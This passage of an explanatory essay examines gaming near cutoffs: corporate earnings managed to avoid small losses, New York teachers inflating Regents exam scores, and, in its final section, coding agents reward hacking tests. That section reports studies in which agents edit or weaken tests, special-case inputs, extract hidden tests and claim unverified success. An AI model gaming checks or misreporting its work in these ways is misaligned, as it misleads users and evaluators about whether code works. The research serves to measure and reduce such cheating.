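For the largest companies, an interval of $100,000 is far too narrow to reveal this. Managers who can shift $2 million will empty the 20 intervals just below zero, so the first one won't look unusual beside its neighbours. For the smallest companies, the same interval is so wide that it includes many losses too big to hide. Those small companies also made up most of the results close to zero in Durtschi and Easton's charts.

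With the adjusted intervals, the number of companies jumped clearly at zero profit, measured in plain dollars, in the three groups of larger companies. The result for the smallest companies was inconclusive because they most often reported a tiny profit, and it is hard to tell how high that peak would naturally be. Burgstahler and Chuk based the new intervals on earlier studies and on the size of error that auditors usually tolerate, although changing intervals could look like searching for a jump.

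They also measured how much of the jump the difference in share prices could explain. When they scaled profits by market value, there were 762 more companies in the first interval above zero than in the first one below. Companies that earned one cent a share had higher share prices than those that lost one cent only among shares costing less than $1. Companies with shares in that price range accounted for 13 of the 762, so the difference in share prices does contribute to the jump but explains less than 2 percent of it.

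A separate problem is that dividing by market value excludes companies without a share price, many of which make small losses. If 75 listed companies are just below zero and 175 are just above, the ratio is 2.3. Adding 125 unlisted companies to each side makes the totals 200 and 300, and the ratio falls to 1.5. Burgstahler and Chuk accept that unlisted companies dilute the jump, but this doesn't explain why listed companies have one. When they measured size by sales, so they could include companies without a share price, the jump remained in the three larger groups.

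The number of companies also jumps where profits per share reach a multiple of ten cents, and especially at $1. Differences between profitable and loss-making companies can't explain these jumps, because a company that earns 99 cents a share and one that earns $1 are both profitable. Round numbers themselves seem to be cutoffs.

David Burgstahler was defending his own earlier finding, but I expect even a sceptic to accept the main point that dividing earnings by market value can't cause a jump that appears in plain dollars.

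### Taxes and one-off losses

Roychowdhury summarizes a different explanation from William Beaver, Maureen McNichols and Karen Nelson, who argue that taxes and unusually large losses are at least partly responsible for the jump.

Suppose that, before tax, 100 companies fall in each $100,000 range of profit or loss. The government taxes profits at 20 percent and gives no refund for losses. A company that earns $125,000 keeps $100,000, so the 125 companies with profits of up to $125,000 before tax end up between zero and $100,000 after it. The number with losses of up to $100,000 stays at 100. The tax has created a jump in the number of companies at zero without any earnings management.

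But this tax only increases the number of small profits, and it can't explain a shortage of small losses because it doesn't change losses. Large one-off costs could explain the shortage, since a company that would have lost a little may lose a lot after closing a factory or losing a lawsuit.

Managers have some control over when to record such costs. Lanier (2003) found that they were more likely to write down the value of assets when they had little room to avoid narrowly missing a benchmark. This supports de la Rosa and Niebuhr's suggestion that some of the missing small losses became bigger ones. Assuming that all of them were turned into profits would therefore overestimate how often near misses lead to inflated results.

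### What happened after 2002?

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their company's accounts, and it sets severe penalties for false statements. Managers must also assess the company's internal financial controls every year, and outside auditors check the assessment.

Thomas Gilliam, Frank Heflin and Jeffrey Paterson reported in 2015 that the jump at zero appeared in every year but one from 1976 to 2002, and in no year from 2003 to 2012. As Burgstahler and Chuk emphasize, the effects of scaling and sample selection had not changed, so those effects can't explain why the jump disappeared.

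The European Union adopted a similar but weaker reform in 2006, which member states had to apply by 2008. It strengthened the rules in 2014, with effect from 2016. The European rules made auditors more independent and put them under public supervision, but they had no equivalent of the American rules on personal certification and internal controls. Chardonnens and Wallmeier compared 65,052 annual results from American companies with 50,625 from European ones. For each year, they estimated the share of expected small losses (up to 1.5 percent of assets) that was missing. The table gives simple averages of their yearly estimates.

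| Period | Small losses missing in the US | Small losses missing in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1995 | 30% | 34% |
| 1996–2002 | 13% | 28% |
| 2003–2019 | 6% | 25% |

Chardonnens and Wallmeier found that the shortage of small losses persisted in Europe, with no significant change after either reform. In the US the shortage almost disappeared, but about 70 percent of the decline came before 2003, and they found no significant separate effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Dechow and colleagues had already noticed the decline in data that ended before the Act.

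The Act may have ended a pattern that was already fading, but it can't have caused most of the decline. Chardonnens and Wallmeier mention two other possible causes, changes in the New York Stock Exchange's listing requirements and the arrival of many internet companies in the late 1990s. Young companies that expect to lose money for years have little reason to hide a small loss.

Japan introduced its own version of the Act in 2008, and the jump at zero in Japanese companies' earnings also remained. This could mean that only the American rules were strict enough to remove the jump, or that American managers had come to care less about small losses for other reasons.

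The European results are further evidence against a purely statistical explanation. Chardonnens and Wallmeier treated both regions the same way, and the contrast remained when they matched companies by industry and size. To explain it, a flaw in the method would have had to stop affecting the American results but continue to affect the European ones. Differences in tax or accounting law could still explain part of the contrast. Before the European reform, about 29 percent of expected small losses were missing in countries with legal systems based on written codes, such as France and Germany, compared with about 14 percent in the UK and the US, which have common-law systems.

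### Are the nearest misses the likeliest to move?

The European figures also suggest that companies closer to zero were more likely to avoid a loss. On average, 37 percent of the expected losses of up to 0.5 percent of assets were missing, compared with 28 percent of those up to 1.5 percent. If losses would otherwise have been spread evenly across this range, about 24 percent of those between 0.5 and 1.5 percent were missing.

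However, the method could produce some of this difference. Chardonnens and Wallmeier estimated the smooth baseline by blending the counts on both sides of zero. Even if small losses were equally scarce at every distance below zero, the blended curve would rise toward the more crowded side above zero, so the gap between the curve and the actual count would look biggest next to zero.

We also have a good theoretical reason to expect the pattern. Burgstahler and Chuk assume that avoiding a loss brings a fixed benefit, while the downside of shifting profit grows with the amount shifted, as in the model of lying described earlier. If so, managers would close small shortfalls and leave large ones alone. But they used this assumption to design their test, so the jump they found doesn't independently confirm it.

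### Did managers stop, or aim for something else?

American managers might have responded to closer scrutiny of their accounts by relying more on discounts and spending cuts. In surveys that Roychowdhury cites, financial executives said they were more willing to change operating decisions than accruals. But this switch would not remove the jump at zero, because a company can turn a small loss into a small profit by cutting its advertising, just as it can by changing its bad-debt estimate.

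For the same reason, the fall in the American figures doesn't measure how much fraud the Act prevented. The Act made false accounts riskier, but companies could still offer a legal December discount as easily as before. If the Act had stopped only misreporting, any pile-up caused by real decisions should have remained.

More plausibly, managers shifted their attention to a different cutoff. Dechow and colleagues found that the pile-ups at zero and at last year's profit had shrunk over time, while the one at analysts' forecasts had grown. A company expected to earn 50 cents a share gains little from showing that it is profitable, but it may work hard to turn 49 cents into 50.

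This doesn't show that the same managers switched from one cutoff to the other, or that they broke any rules. A company can also meet a forecast by persuading analysts to lower it, which would add to the pile-up without changing the company's profit.

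## Who lifts exam scores over the pass mark, and what follows?

Company managers adjust their own business's results, but a teacher can lift a pupil's score over the pass mark without the pupil doing anything. New York City's teachers did this for about 40 percent of near misses in the 1.6 million Regents exams that Dee and colleagues studied. This is strong evidence that people will cheat to rescue someone else, but not direct evidence of how they react to a near miss of their own.

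### How the teachers scored the exams

To graduate, pupils had to pass Regents exams in English, maths, science, American history and global history. At first, a score of 55 in each subject was enough for the lowest diploma, and 65 in each earned a more prestigious one. The state then phased out the lowest diploma. Most pupils who started high school in 2008 or later had to retake any exam they scored below 65 on, or leave without a diploma.

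Each exam normally combined multiple-choice questions with written answers, and teachers at the pupil's own school marked both. *Manipulation in the Grading of New York's Regents Examinations* (Dee, Jacob and McCrary, 2011) describes the official procedure. Two teachers rated each English essay separately, and a third rated it if the first two were more than a point apart. In maths, three teachers divided up the written questions so that nobody marked more than a third of them. The school then used a chart to convert the total into a score out of 100.

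These rules required a second marking of maths and science scripts that scored from 60 to 64, so a teacher who received one for that marking could guess that the pupil had narrowly failed.

One generous grading decision was often enough to change the result. On the June 2009 English exam, a pupil with 17 correct multiple-choice answers scored 63 with 15 essay points and 67 with 16.

### Were they correcting honest mistakes?

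In maths and science, almost all the extra scores were at exactly 55 or 65. Honest second marking would also have moved some pupils over the pass mark, but it would have spread the scores out, lifting some pupils well past 65 and dropping others below 60.

The English exams provide a separate check, because one essay point was usually worth four points on the final scale. If teachers had been correcting mistakes, they would have raised some pupils from 60 to 64 as well as others from 64 to 68, so new 64s would have partly replaced the old ones. But scores of 64 were, if anything, slightly less common than scores of 61 to 63.

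In June 2001, the chemistry exam had only multiple-choice questions, so no one could raise a score by marking an essay generously. Scores still piled up at 55 and 65, though less than in similar exams from that time. New York City's tests for younger pupils also had important cutoffs, but the state marked those tests centrally, and their scores showed no pile-up.

State officials had independent experts re-mark a random sample of exams from June 2005. Dee, Jacob and McCrary report that the experts gave 80 percent of them a lower score than the school had. In about a third of cases, the difference was large enough to matter, perhaps as much as 10 points on the final scale. The review covered few pupils and schools, so these percentages may not be typical.

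Because the sample was random, it also suggests that teachers marked generously even when a pupil was far from a cutoff. That generosity doesn't show up as a pile-up of scores at the cutoff, so total inflation may have been greater than the published estimates.

### Did it matter how far short a pupil was?

In maths and science, the missing scores were spread evenly from 60 to 64. The simplest interpretation is that teachers were about as willing to raise the score of a pupil five points short as that of a pupil one point short. But Dee and colleagues found no significant shortage of scores just below 60.

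The sudden stop at 60 looks more like an effect of the re-scoring rule, which sent scripts with 60 points back to a teacher but not scripts with 59, than of teachers' reluctance to tell a bigger lie. If reluctance were the cause, we would expect the lifting to fade gradually as scores fell.

English had no such rule, but its scoring scale created a similar step. A pupil with 61 to 64 points usually needed one more essay point to pass, while a pupil with 60 needed two. Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers were much less willing to manipulate scores in the second case. This fits the idea that small lies are easier to justify, but changing two ratings also takes more work and may require more colleagues to go along.

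### What changed when the rules did

In February 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the suspicious scores, which it had obtained through a freedom-of-information request. That May, the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring exams that fell just below a cutoff. It later barred teachers from scoring their own pupils' exams, starting in January 2013. The city tried out central marking early, and 164 of the 330 high schools in the study took part in June 2012.

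The table gives the estimated share of scores near the 65 cutoff that teachers inflated.

| June exams | Rules | Schools that joined the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Re-scoring allowed, marking in school | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | No re-scoring, marking in school | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | No re-scoring, central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | No re-scoring, central marking everywhere | 0.6% | 1.4% |

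The re-scoring ban probably wasn't the only cause of the fall in 2011. Newspapers had just exposed the practice, so some teachers may have stopped because they were afraid of getting caught.

The 2012 results are better evidence, because every school had experienced the same publicity and ban. Inflation stayed at about 12 percent where teachers still marked their own school's exams and almost disappeared where they didn't. City officials said they used no formula to pick schools for the trial, and the two groups had similar exam results beforehand. We can't tell whether central marking would have worked as well on its own, because no school tried it while re-scoring was allowed.

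### Why did teachers do it?

Teachers may have inflated scores to protect their school's reputation or their own pay. Federal and city authorities judged high schools partly on their Regents results. In a randomized experiment, some schools could also earn up to $3,000 for each unionized staff member by meeting a target that depended partly on Regents pass rates. To test this, Dee and colleagues compared the share of near-cutoff scores that teachers inflated under more and less pressure.

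| Source of pressure | Less pressure | More pressure |
|---|---|---|
| School accountability systems | 60% before they began | 42% afterwards |
| Federal progress target in the previous year | 43.8% in schools that met it | 44.1% in schools that missed it |
| City's grade for the school in the previous year | 42.1% with an A or B | 43.4% with a D or F |
| Bonus experiment | 44.2% in schools without a bonus | 41.3% in schools with one |

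None of these comparisons suggests that pressure on schools was the main cause. But the bonus experiment is a weak test of personal greed because the whole school had to meet the target. Raising one pupil's score would have done little to improve a teacher's chance of a bonus.

Helping pupils graduate can't have been teachers' only motive. Dee and colleagues found that teachers also inflated about 37 percent of scores just below 65 on chemistry, physics and advanced maths exams, which pupils didn't need for a basic diploma.

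The remaining explanation is that teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. Andrews (2016), in *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences*, quotes Thomas Dee calling the main motive "altruistic". Two further results support him. As the 55 cutoff became less important for graduation, inflation declined there and became substantial at 65, where failing now had worse consequences for pupils. Teachers were also less likely to raise scores near a cutoff for pupils with many absences or a record of bad behaviour. This difference disappeared when the researchers randomly reassigned behaviour records among pupils at the same school, which suggests that teachers used what they knew about individuals.

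Near a cutoff, teachers inflated 43.0 percent of scores for pupils who had done well in eighth grade and 44.2 percent for the rest. These published figures don't support Andrews's further claim that teachers particularly wanted to help pupils with a record of high achievement.

The case for altruism still rests mostly on ruling out other motives. Nobody asked the teachers, and the data don't identify who marked each exam. Some teachers might have wanted to avoid an angry parent or another year with the same pupil, and neither motive would show up in these comparisons.

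Local habits also mattered. Teachers inflated about 24 percent of near-cutoff scores at a school at the 10th percentile for inflation, and 56 percent at one at the 90th. Within a school, the inflation rate in one subject was only weakly related to the rates in most others. The exception was the two history exams, which the same group of teachers probably marked.

These habits seem to have depended on particular teachers. Suppose a school's English teachers inflated scores at a rate 10 percentage points above average in 2004–2006. The study's estimates imply that the rate would still be about 9 points above average in 2007–2009 if they all stayed, but less than 1 point above if they all left.

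Teachers elsewhere have had other reasons to tamper with scores. Dee and colleagues cite a study of Chicago primary schools in which cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Andrews describes how teachers in Atlanta, under intense pressure from their superiors, changed pupils' multiple-choice answers. A study of southern Italy attributes some manipulation to teachers who didn't bother to copy out answer sheets properly.

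### Cheating for someone else

Several explanations for why near misses tempt people to cheat apply less well when the cheat is helping someone else. A teacher who marks a script at 64 may feel sorry for the pupil, but has not missed a goal and so has no personal failure to hide and no reward to claim.

Other explanations still apply. One extra point on an essay is a small change that a teacher can defend as a matter of judgment. Teachers may also find cheating easier to excuse when they can think of it as kindness to a pupil. A teacher who would never cheat for personal gain might therefore inflate a pupil's score without much guilt. The Regents data can't test this, because they don't include cases where the same teachers could cheat for themselves.

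For the same reason, we can't judge the pupils' honesty from the 40 percent figure. They couldn't mark their own exams, and many of those who benefited probably never knew.

### Who gained and who lost?

Dee and colleagues used the reforms as a natural experiment to find out how an inflated score affected a pupil. They followed pupils from before and after 2011, and compared the change in results among those who scored close to 65 with the change among those who scored higher. The reforms should have had little effect on the higher scorers, because teachers had no reason to inflate a safe pass.

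After the reforms, the share of pupils near the cutoff who passed at the first attempt fell by 27.2 percentage points, and their graduation rate fell by 4.6 points. If the lost passes caused all of the fall in graduation, the effect for each pupil who lost one was

4.6 / 27.2 = about 17 percentage points.

An inflated score therefore made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate within four years. The effect was still about 16 points after six years, so inflation didn't just let pupils graduate sooner.

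An inflated score also made pupils about 10 percentage points less likely to take the courses required for an advanced diploma. Dee and colleagues think that some pupils who barely passed never properly learned the basics, while those who failed had to study them again. The drop was concentrated in advanced maths, among pupils who had narrowly failed the introductory maths exam.

The result for advanced courses is much less certain than the one for graduation. With the margin of error, it could be anywhere from roughly zero to 20 points, compared with about 13 to 21 for graduation.

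We can see how both effects are possible by imagining 100 pupils who would have received an inflated pass before the reforms but failed after them. The study's estimates imply that:

- About 50 retook the exam, passed within two years and graduated with an ordinary diploma.
- About 23 never passed, but would have missed out on a diploma anyway because they failed some other requirement.
- About 17 never passed and did not graduate, although an inflated score would have got them through.
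- About 10 retook the exam, passed and went on to the advanced courses, which they would not have taken after an inflated pass.

For nearly three-quarters of these pupils, the inflated score would have changed neither outcome, though it would have saved many of them a retake. It would have helped the 17 and hurt the 10. A teacher looking at a script marked 64 could not reliably tell which group the pupil was in.

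Dee and colleagues found that the gain in graduation was, if anything, somewhat larger among pupils with higher earlier test scores, and that the loss of advanced courses was larger among those with lower scores. These results don't support their abstract, which describes the pupils who gained as less advanced and at risk of dropping out, and those who lost as more advanced. The researchers may be right that pupils close to dropping out benefit most, but earlier scores don't seem to identify those pupils.

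Teachers inflated 6.6 percent of Black and Hispanic pupils' exams to a pass, compared with 3.6 percent of white and Asian pupils' exams, because more of the Black and Hispanic pupils' scores fell near a cutoff. Among near misses, teachers inflated a slightly smaller share for Black and Hispanic pupils (43 percent) than for white and Asian pupils (47 percent). Dee and colleagues estimate that without any inflation, the gap in graduation rates between Black and white pupils would have been 16.1 percentage points instead of 15.6.

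Across the city, score inflation allowed about 1,000 more pupils to graduate each year. Some of the harm probably fell on people outside this group. Pupils at stricter schools had to compete with others whose scores were too high, and employers could learn a little less from a diploma about what its holder knew. The study couldn't measure this harm.

### Sweden, Romania and Finland

Swedish teachers also mark their own schools' national tests, but these tests mainly help them apply the same standards across the country, and teachers set the grades that matter themselves. A Swedish teacher who lifts a test score over a grade boundary therefore influences a later judgment about the pupil's grade, while a New York teacher could decide whether a pupil had met a graduation requirement.

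Rebecca Diamond and Petra Persson (2016) nevertheless found substantial manipulation at the grade boundaries in Sweden. According to Dee and colleagues' summary of their results, pupils with inflated scores completed half a year to a year more education. Low-skilled pupils gained most, and there was some evidence that they later earned more.

Both studies find that a small favour from a grader can have lasting effects, but their methods differ. Diamond and Persson had no reform to study, so they compared pupils whose scores fell in the range that teachers might have changed with pupils just outside it. This comparison is fair only if they fully allowed for differences in ability between the two groups. The New York study instead assumes that, without the reforms, pupils near the cutoff would have followed the same trend as higher scorers.

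Romanian authorities installed cameras to stop cheating in the school-leaving exam. A study by Oana Borcan, Mikael Lindahl and Andreea Mitrut (2017) found that the cameras greatly reduced fraud, but also that fewer poor pupils got into college. The New York reforms similarly reduced cheating while harming some disadvantaged pupils. However, another study found that pupils from American middle schools where cheating had occurred were more likely to drop out of high school later, so it doesn't follow that cheating generally helps disadvantaged pupils.

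In Finland, teachers mark their pupils' digital school-leaving exams first. Randomly assigned graders who don't know the pupils then mark the same answers and decide the official result. Researchers can compare the two marks directly instead of estimating what an honest mark would have been. The teacher's mark doesn't count, though, so a teacher can't lift a pupil over the pass mark by adding a point. The Finnish marks can reveal favouritism, but they are a poor test of how teachers behave when their marks decide who passes.

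### Extra teaching for pupils near the line

Schools can also change results near a cutoff without falsifying anything. Suppose the pass mark is 65, a teacher has 30 spare hours, and every 10 hours of tuition raises a pupil's score by five points. The teacher could raise three pupils from 60 to 65, or one pupil from 50 to 65. If the authorities judge the school by the number of passes, it has good reason to help the three pupils at 60 instead of the one at 50.

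Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied how Chicago pupils' test scores changed after a school accountability reform in 1996 and after the federal No Child Left Behind law, introduced in 2002. Both times, reading and maths scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. Better teaching overall should have helped the weakest pupils too, so the pattern suggests that schools concentrated on pupils with a realistic chance of reaching the required standard.

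The pupils who got this help really did better on the tests, so an independent examiner would confirm their scores. Extra teaching should also raise scores less precisely than inflated marking, because teachers have to choose whom to help before the exam, when they can only guess who will end up near the pass mark, and they can't control the final score. We therefore expect more pupils to finish somewhat above the pass mark, without a spike exactly on it.

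The harm also falls on different pupils. In New York, inflated marking may have held back some of the pupils it was meant to help. In Chicago, the pupils who lost out were probably those too far below the standard to reach it in time, even with extra lessons.

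## How do coding agents cheat on tests, and how often?

Unlike pupils in New York, a coding agent can often change the tests it has to pass. In many set-ups, it can also read the tests before it starts and run them repeatedly as it changes its program. Published cheating rates range from about 1 percent of attempts to 100 percent, depending on the model, the instructions and what the researchers count as cheating.

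### Where the shortcuts come in

A coding agent works in a loop:

1. It reads the task and looks through the existing code, often including the tests.
2. It edits the code.
3. It runs the tests.
4. It reads the error messages, which often give the input that failed, the expected answer and the program's actual answer.
5. It edits the code again, and repeats the last two steps until the tests pass or it gives up.

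An agent can special-case a test once it knows the test's input and expected answer, either from the test file or from an error message. In the leap-year example, an error message that 1900 should return "no" is all the agent needs to write a line for 1900. The same message would help an honest agent notice that it had forgotten the rule about centuries.

An agent with permission to change the test files can edit them whenever it edits code, but this helps the agent only if the grader uses the edited files. Some graders restore the original tests before scoring the program.

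The small Microsoft agent described in *FrogNano* followed this loop closely. Across 12,800 training runs, about 40 percent of its reading and searching came in the first fifth of a run, and about 40 percent of its checking came in the last fifth. Training also raised the share of runs with at least one check from 53 to 94 percent on the same set of tasks. More checking should produce better programs, but the agent also sees more failing tests and has more chances to take a shortcut.

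### Cheating, failing and misreporting

*FrogNano* sorts suspicious behaviour into 17 numbered categories, only some of which count as reward hacking. The table groups the main ones with innocent behaviour that a careless investigator might mistake for them.

| What the agent did | Classification |
|---|---|
| Weakened, skipped or removed a check in an existing test | Reward hacking |
| Added a branch that steers the reported example around the bug | Reward hacking |
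| Suppressed the reported error without fixing its cause | Reward hacking |
| Obtained the official fix or the hidden tests | Reward hacking |
| Attempted a general fix that turned out to be wrong | Ordinary failure |
| Submitted nothing | Ordinary failure |
| Wrote a throwaway test to reproduce the bug | Normal work |
| Updated a test to match behaviour that the task asked for | Normal work |
| Claimed that the tests passed without ever seeing them pass | Misreporting |
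| Presented a test of its own that could never fail as proof | Misreporting |

An unverified claim of success may mislead the user but doesn't change the automatic score, so the researchers record it separately. The same is true of a test that can't fail. In one such test, the agent checked that every number in a list was either at most 1 or at least 0, which is true of any number.

Special-casing is harder to distinguish from a bad fix. Suppose a calculation goes wrong for tables with five or more rows, and the agent switches to a different method at exactly five rows. This counts as a hack under the guidelines because the threshold comes from the bug report and the original fault is still there. But programs often have good reasons to handle large inputs differently, so the judge has to decide whether this threshold has any purpose beyond avoiding the reported failure.

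The researchers used simple rules to search 2,499 runs for suspicious commands and edits. The rules flagged 546 runs (22 percent), but language models reviewed these more closely and confirmed only 31, about 1 percent of all runs. Other parts of the paper give rates of 2.5 and 3.07 percent. The most common confirmed hack was weakening a test that the grader would later restore, so many of these attempts could not have worked. About five confirmed cases were borderline, because the agent might have changed the test to match a solution it mistakenly believed was correct.

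The paper's claim that no hack led to a solved task is doubtful. Its appendix presents one run as a confirmed hack that could have affected the score. In that run, the agent submitted a patch that was almost identical to the official fix and passed.

### Passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones

Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The tasks had an average of 59 visible tests of single features and 93 held-out tests of combined features. A reference solution passed both sets, so an agent could in principle do the same. The researchers measured reward hacking as the gap between the pass rates on the visible and held-out tests.

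They report that every model could pass nearly all of the visible tests, though some individual runs did much worse. The held-out results varied far more, so a developer who saw only the visible results would have had little idea which programs worked. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between visible and held-out results under each of three methods of searching for a better program.

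The gap also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points (28 in the paper's abstract) for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000. However, size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

This growth may have causes other than more cheating on bigger tasks. The large tasks had about nine times as much code as the small ones on average but almost the same number of visible tests (54 compared with 53), so the tests covered much less of each large program. Doubling a program's features from 10 to 20 also raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190, which gives even an agent that builds each feature honestly many more chances to get a combination wrong.

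One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each type of query, and the parts could not share the information that a combined query needed. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate. In a sample of programs they inspected, such failures were common and deliberate exploits were rare.

They also tested a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the gap came from the compiler accepting invalid programs that it should have rejected. Its developers had relied on a test suite containing only valid programs. The researchers present this as evidence that reward hacking also occurs under human supervision, but I think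 "incomplete testing" describes it better, because the developers had never used these visible tests and so could not have gamed them.

The lookup-table compiler mentioned earlier is a much clearer case of cheating. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search program kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. An automatic search like this can select an occasional shortcut as the final product even if most attempts are honest.

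When Zhao and colleagues gave agents additional visible tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

Ordinary benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing models, have a similar problem. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 4,487 programs that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each program, one AI agent wrote new tests based on the task's instructions and kept only those that the official solution passed. A second agent checked that the instructions required the behaviour being tested. By this method, 34.4 percent of the passing programs broke at least one requirement. The figure was 7.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of 500 real software problems, and 53.6 percent on a much smaller sample of long projects.

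These failures include both cheating and honest oversights. One agent had to produce a smaller compressed file, and it cut off the end of the file to pass the size check, which made the file invalid. Another agent wrote a general solution but overlooked what would happen if a list was copied into itself. Both programs passed the original tests, but only the first agent gamed them. Yao and colleagues also blame some failures on unclear instructions and don't count those against the agent.

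### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong and colleagues avoided much of this ambiguity by giving agents tests that contradicted their instructions. They adapted 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 harder but more self-contained puzzles from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. They made two impossible versions of each task. The "one-off" version, described earlier, changed one expected answer. The "conflicting" version kept the original test and added a second one with a different expected answer to the same question.

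A language model wrote the contradictory tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any version that either the original solution or the unchanged code could pass. They couldn't do this for the LiveCodeBench puzzles, which had no standard solutions, so a program written without cheating might pass a few of those.

The agents had instructions to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 percent. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated more than Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, while newer OpenAI models improved less over older ones.

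GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles. Agents on these puzzles worked on a single function and had no tools, whereas the SWE-bench agents could explore and change a whole project. Most models cheated more on the LiveCodeBench puzzles when they had tools. Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because developers mostly train models with tools.

The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods. They edited tests, special-cased inputs, wrote objects that would compare as equal to anything, and recorded earlier calls so that the code could return a different result when it got the same input again. On the one-off tasks, where the agent has to get only one answer wrong to pass, OpenAI's models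 mostly special-cased inputs.

### Hiding the tests, locking them and letting agents stop

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the rate of apparent cheating fell almost to zero. Most of the few remaining passes came from programs written to handle a wide range of possible demands, so a pass on an impossible task doesn't always mean the agent cheated. Hiding the tests also made agents worse at ordinary tasks, because they could no longer learn from the errors.

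Making the tests read-only preserved that benefit. It greatly reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly edited tests, but it couldn't prevent special-casing.

The wording of the instructions also mattered, especially on the LiveCodeBench puzzles. With the loosest instructions, which asked for a program that followed the specification and passed every test, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85 percent of the conflicting puzzles. No program could do both, but the rates stayed above 85 percent when the researchers removed the demand to pass every test, so the agents weren't favouring the tests only because they had been told to pass them. The rates fell to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3 when the instructions said to stop and explain any faulty test, and not to tailor the code to it.

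Similarly strict instructions helped much less on the SWE-bench tasks, perhaps because an agent that stopped to explain a faulty test could not end the run. The standard set-up required a fixed number of turns and sent another failure message after each unsuccessful submission. The researchers then let agents end a run immediately by asking for human help. The table gives the cheating rates on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

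| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict instructions and a way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | – | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | Much smaller fall |

Giving the agents a way to stop did relatively little harm to their performance on ordinary tasks. The results suggest that most of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 depended on having no accepted way to report a faulty test. That doesn't excuse the cheating, since the agents could have kept submitting an honest program and accepted the failure.

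Repeated feedback had a smaller effect. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate across all the models from 80 to 83 percent on ordinary SWE-bench tasks and the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent on conflicting tasks.

### Newer models

Models have changed a lot since those experiments, and so have the differences between companies. In September and October 2026, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave newer models coding tasks with a test that contradicted the instructions. Each model made 120 attempts.

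| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating attempts that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The two Claude models told the user about the contradiction in 238 of their 240 attempts. Opus 4.1 had cheated on half of the conflicting tasks a year earlier, but the tasks and instructions were different, so we can't tell how much of the change is due to the models. The Gemini result was exploratory, meaning it was not in the plan the researchers registered in advance.

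GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash always rewrote the program to satisfy the faulty test and never edited the test file, so protecting the test files would have made no difference to either model.

Some of these cases are less serious. In 19 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the user a program that matched the faulty test but clearly explained the conflict, so the user could decide which to trust. If we count only the attempts without a clear explanation, its rate falls from 86 to 70 percent.

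The researchers also asked the models what they would do in 200 written dilemmas. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models never chose the shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers did not predict how it would behave on the coding tasks, so asking a model whether it would cheat seems to be a poor substitute for testing it on tasks where it can cheat.

### One model, three scores

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up.

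METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
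|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, with four honest successes, three cheats and three failures. Its success rate is 40 percent if we count the cheats as failures, 70 percent if we count them as successes, and 57 percent if we leave them out. How we treat the cheats therefore determines whether we rate the model as able to do the task at least half the time.

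None of the three ways to score cheating runs shows what the model could have done honestly. Some of those runs might have succeeded without cheating, so counting them as failures could underestimate the model's ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on tasks it couldn't. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

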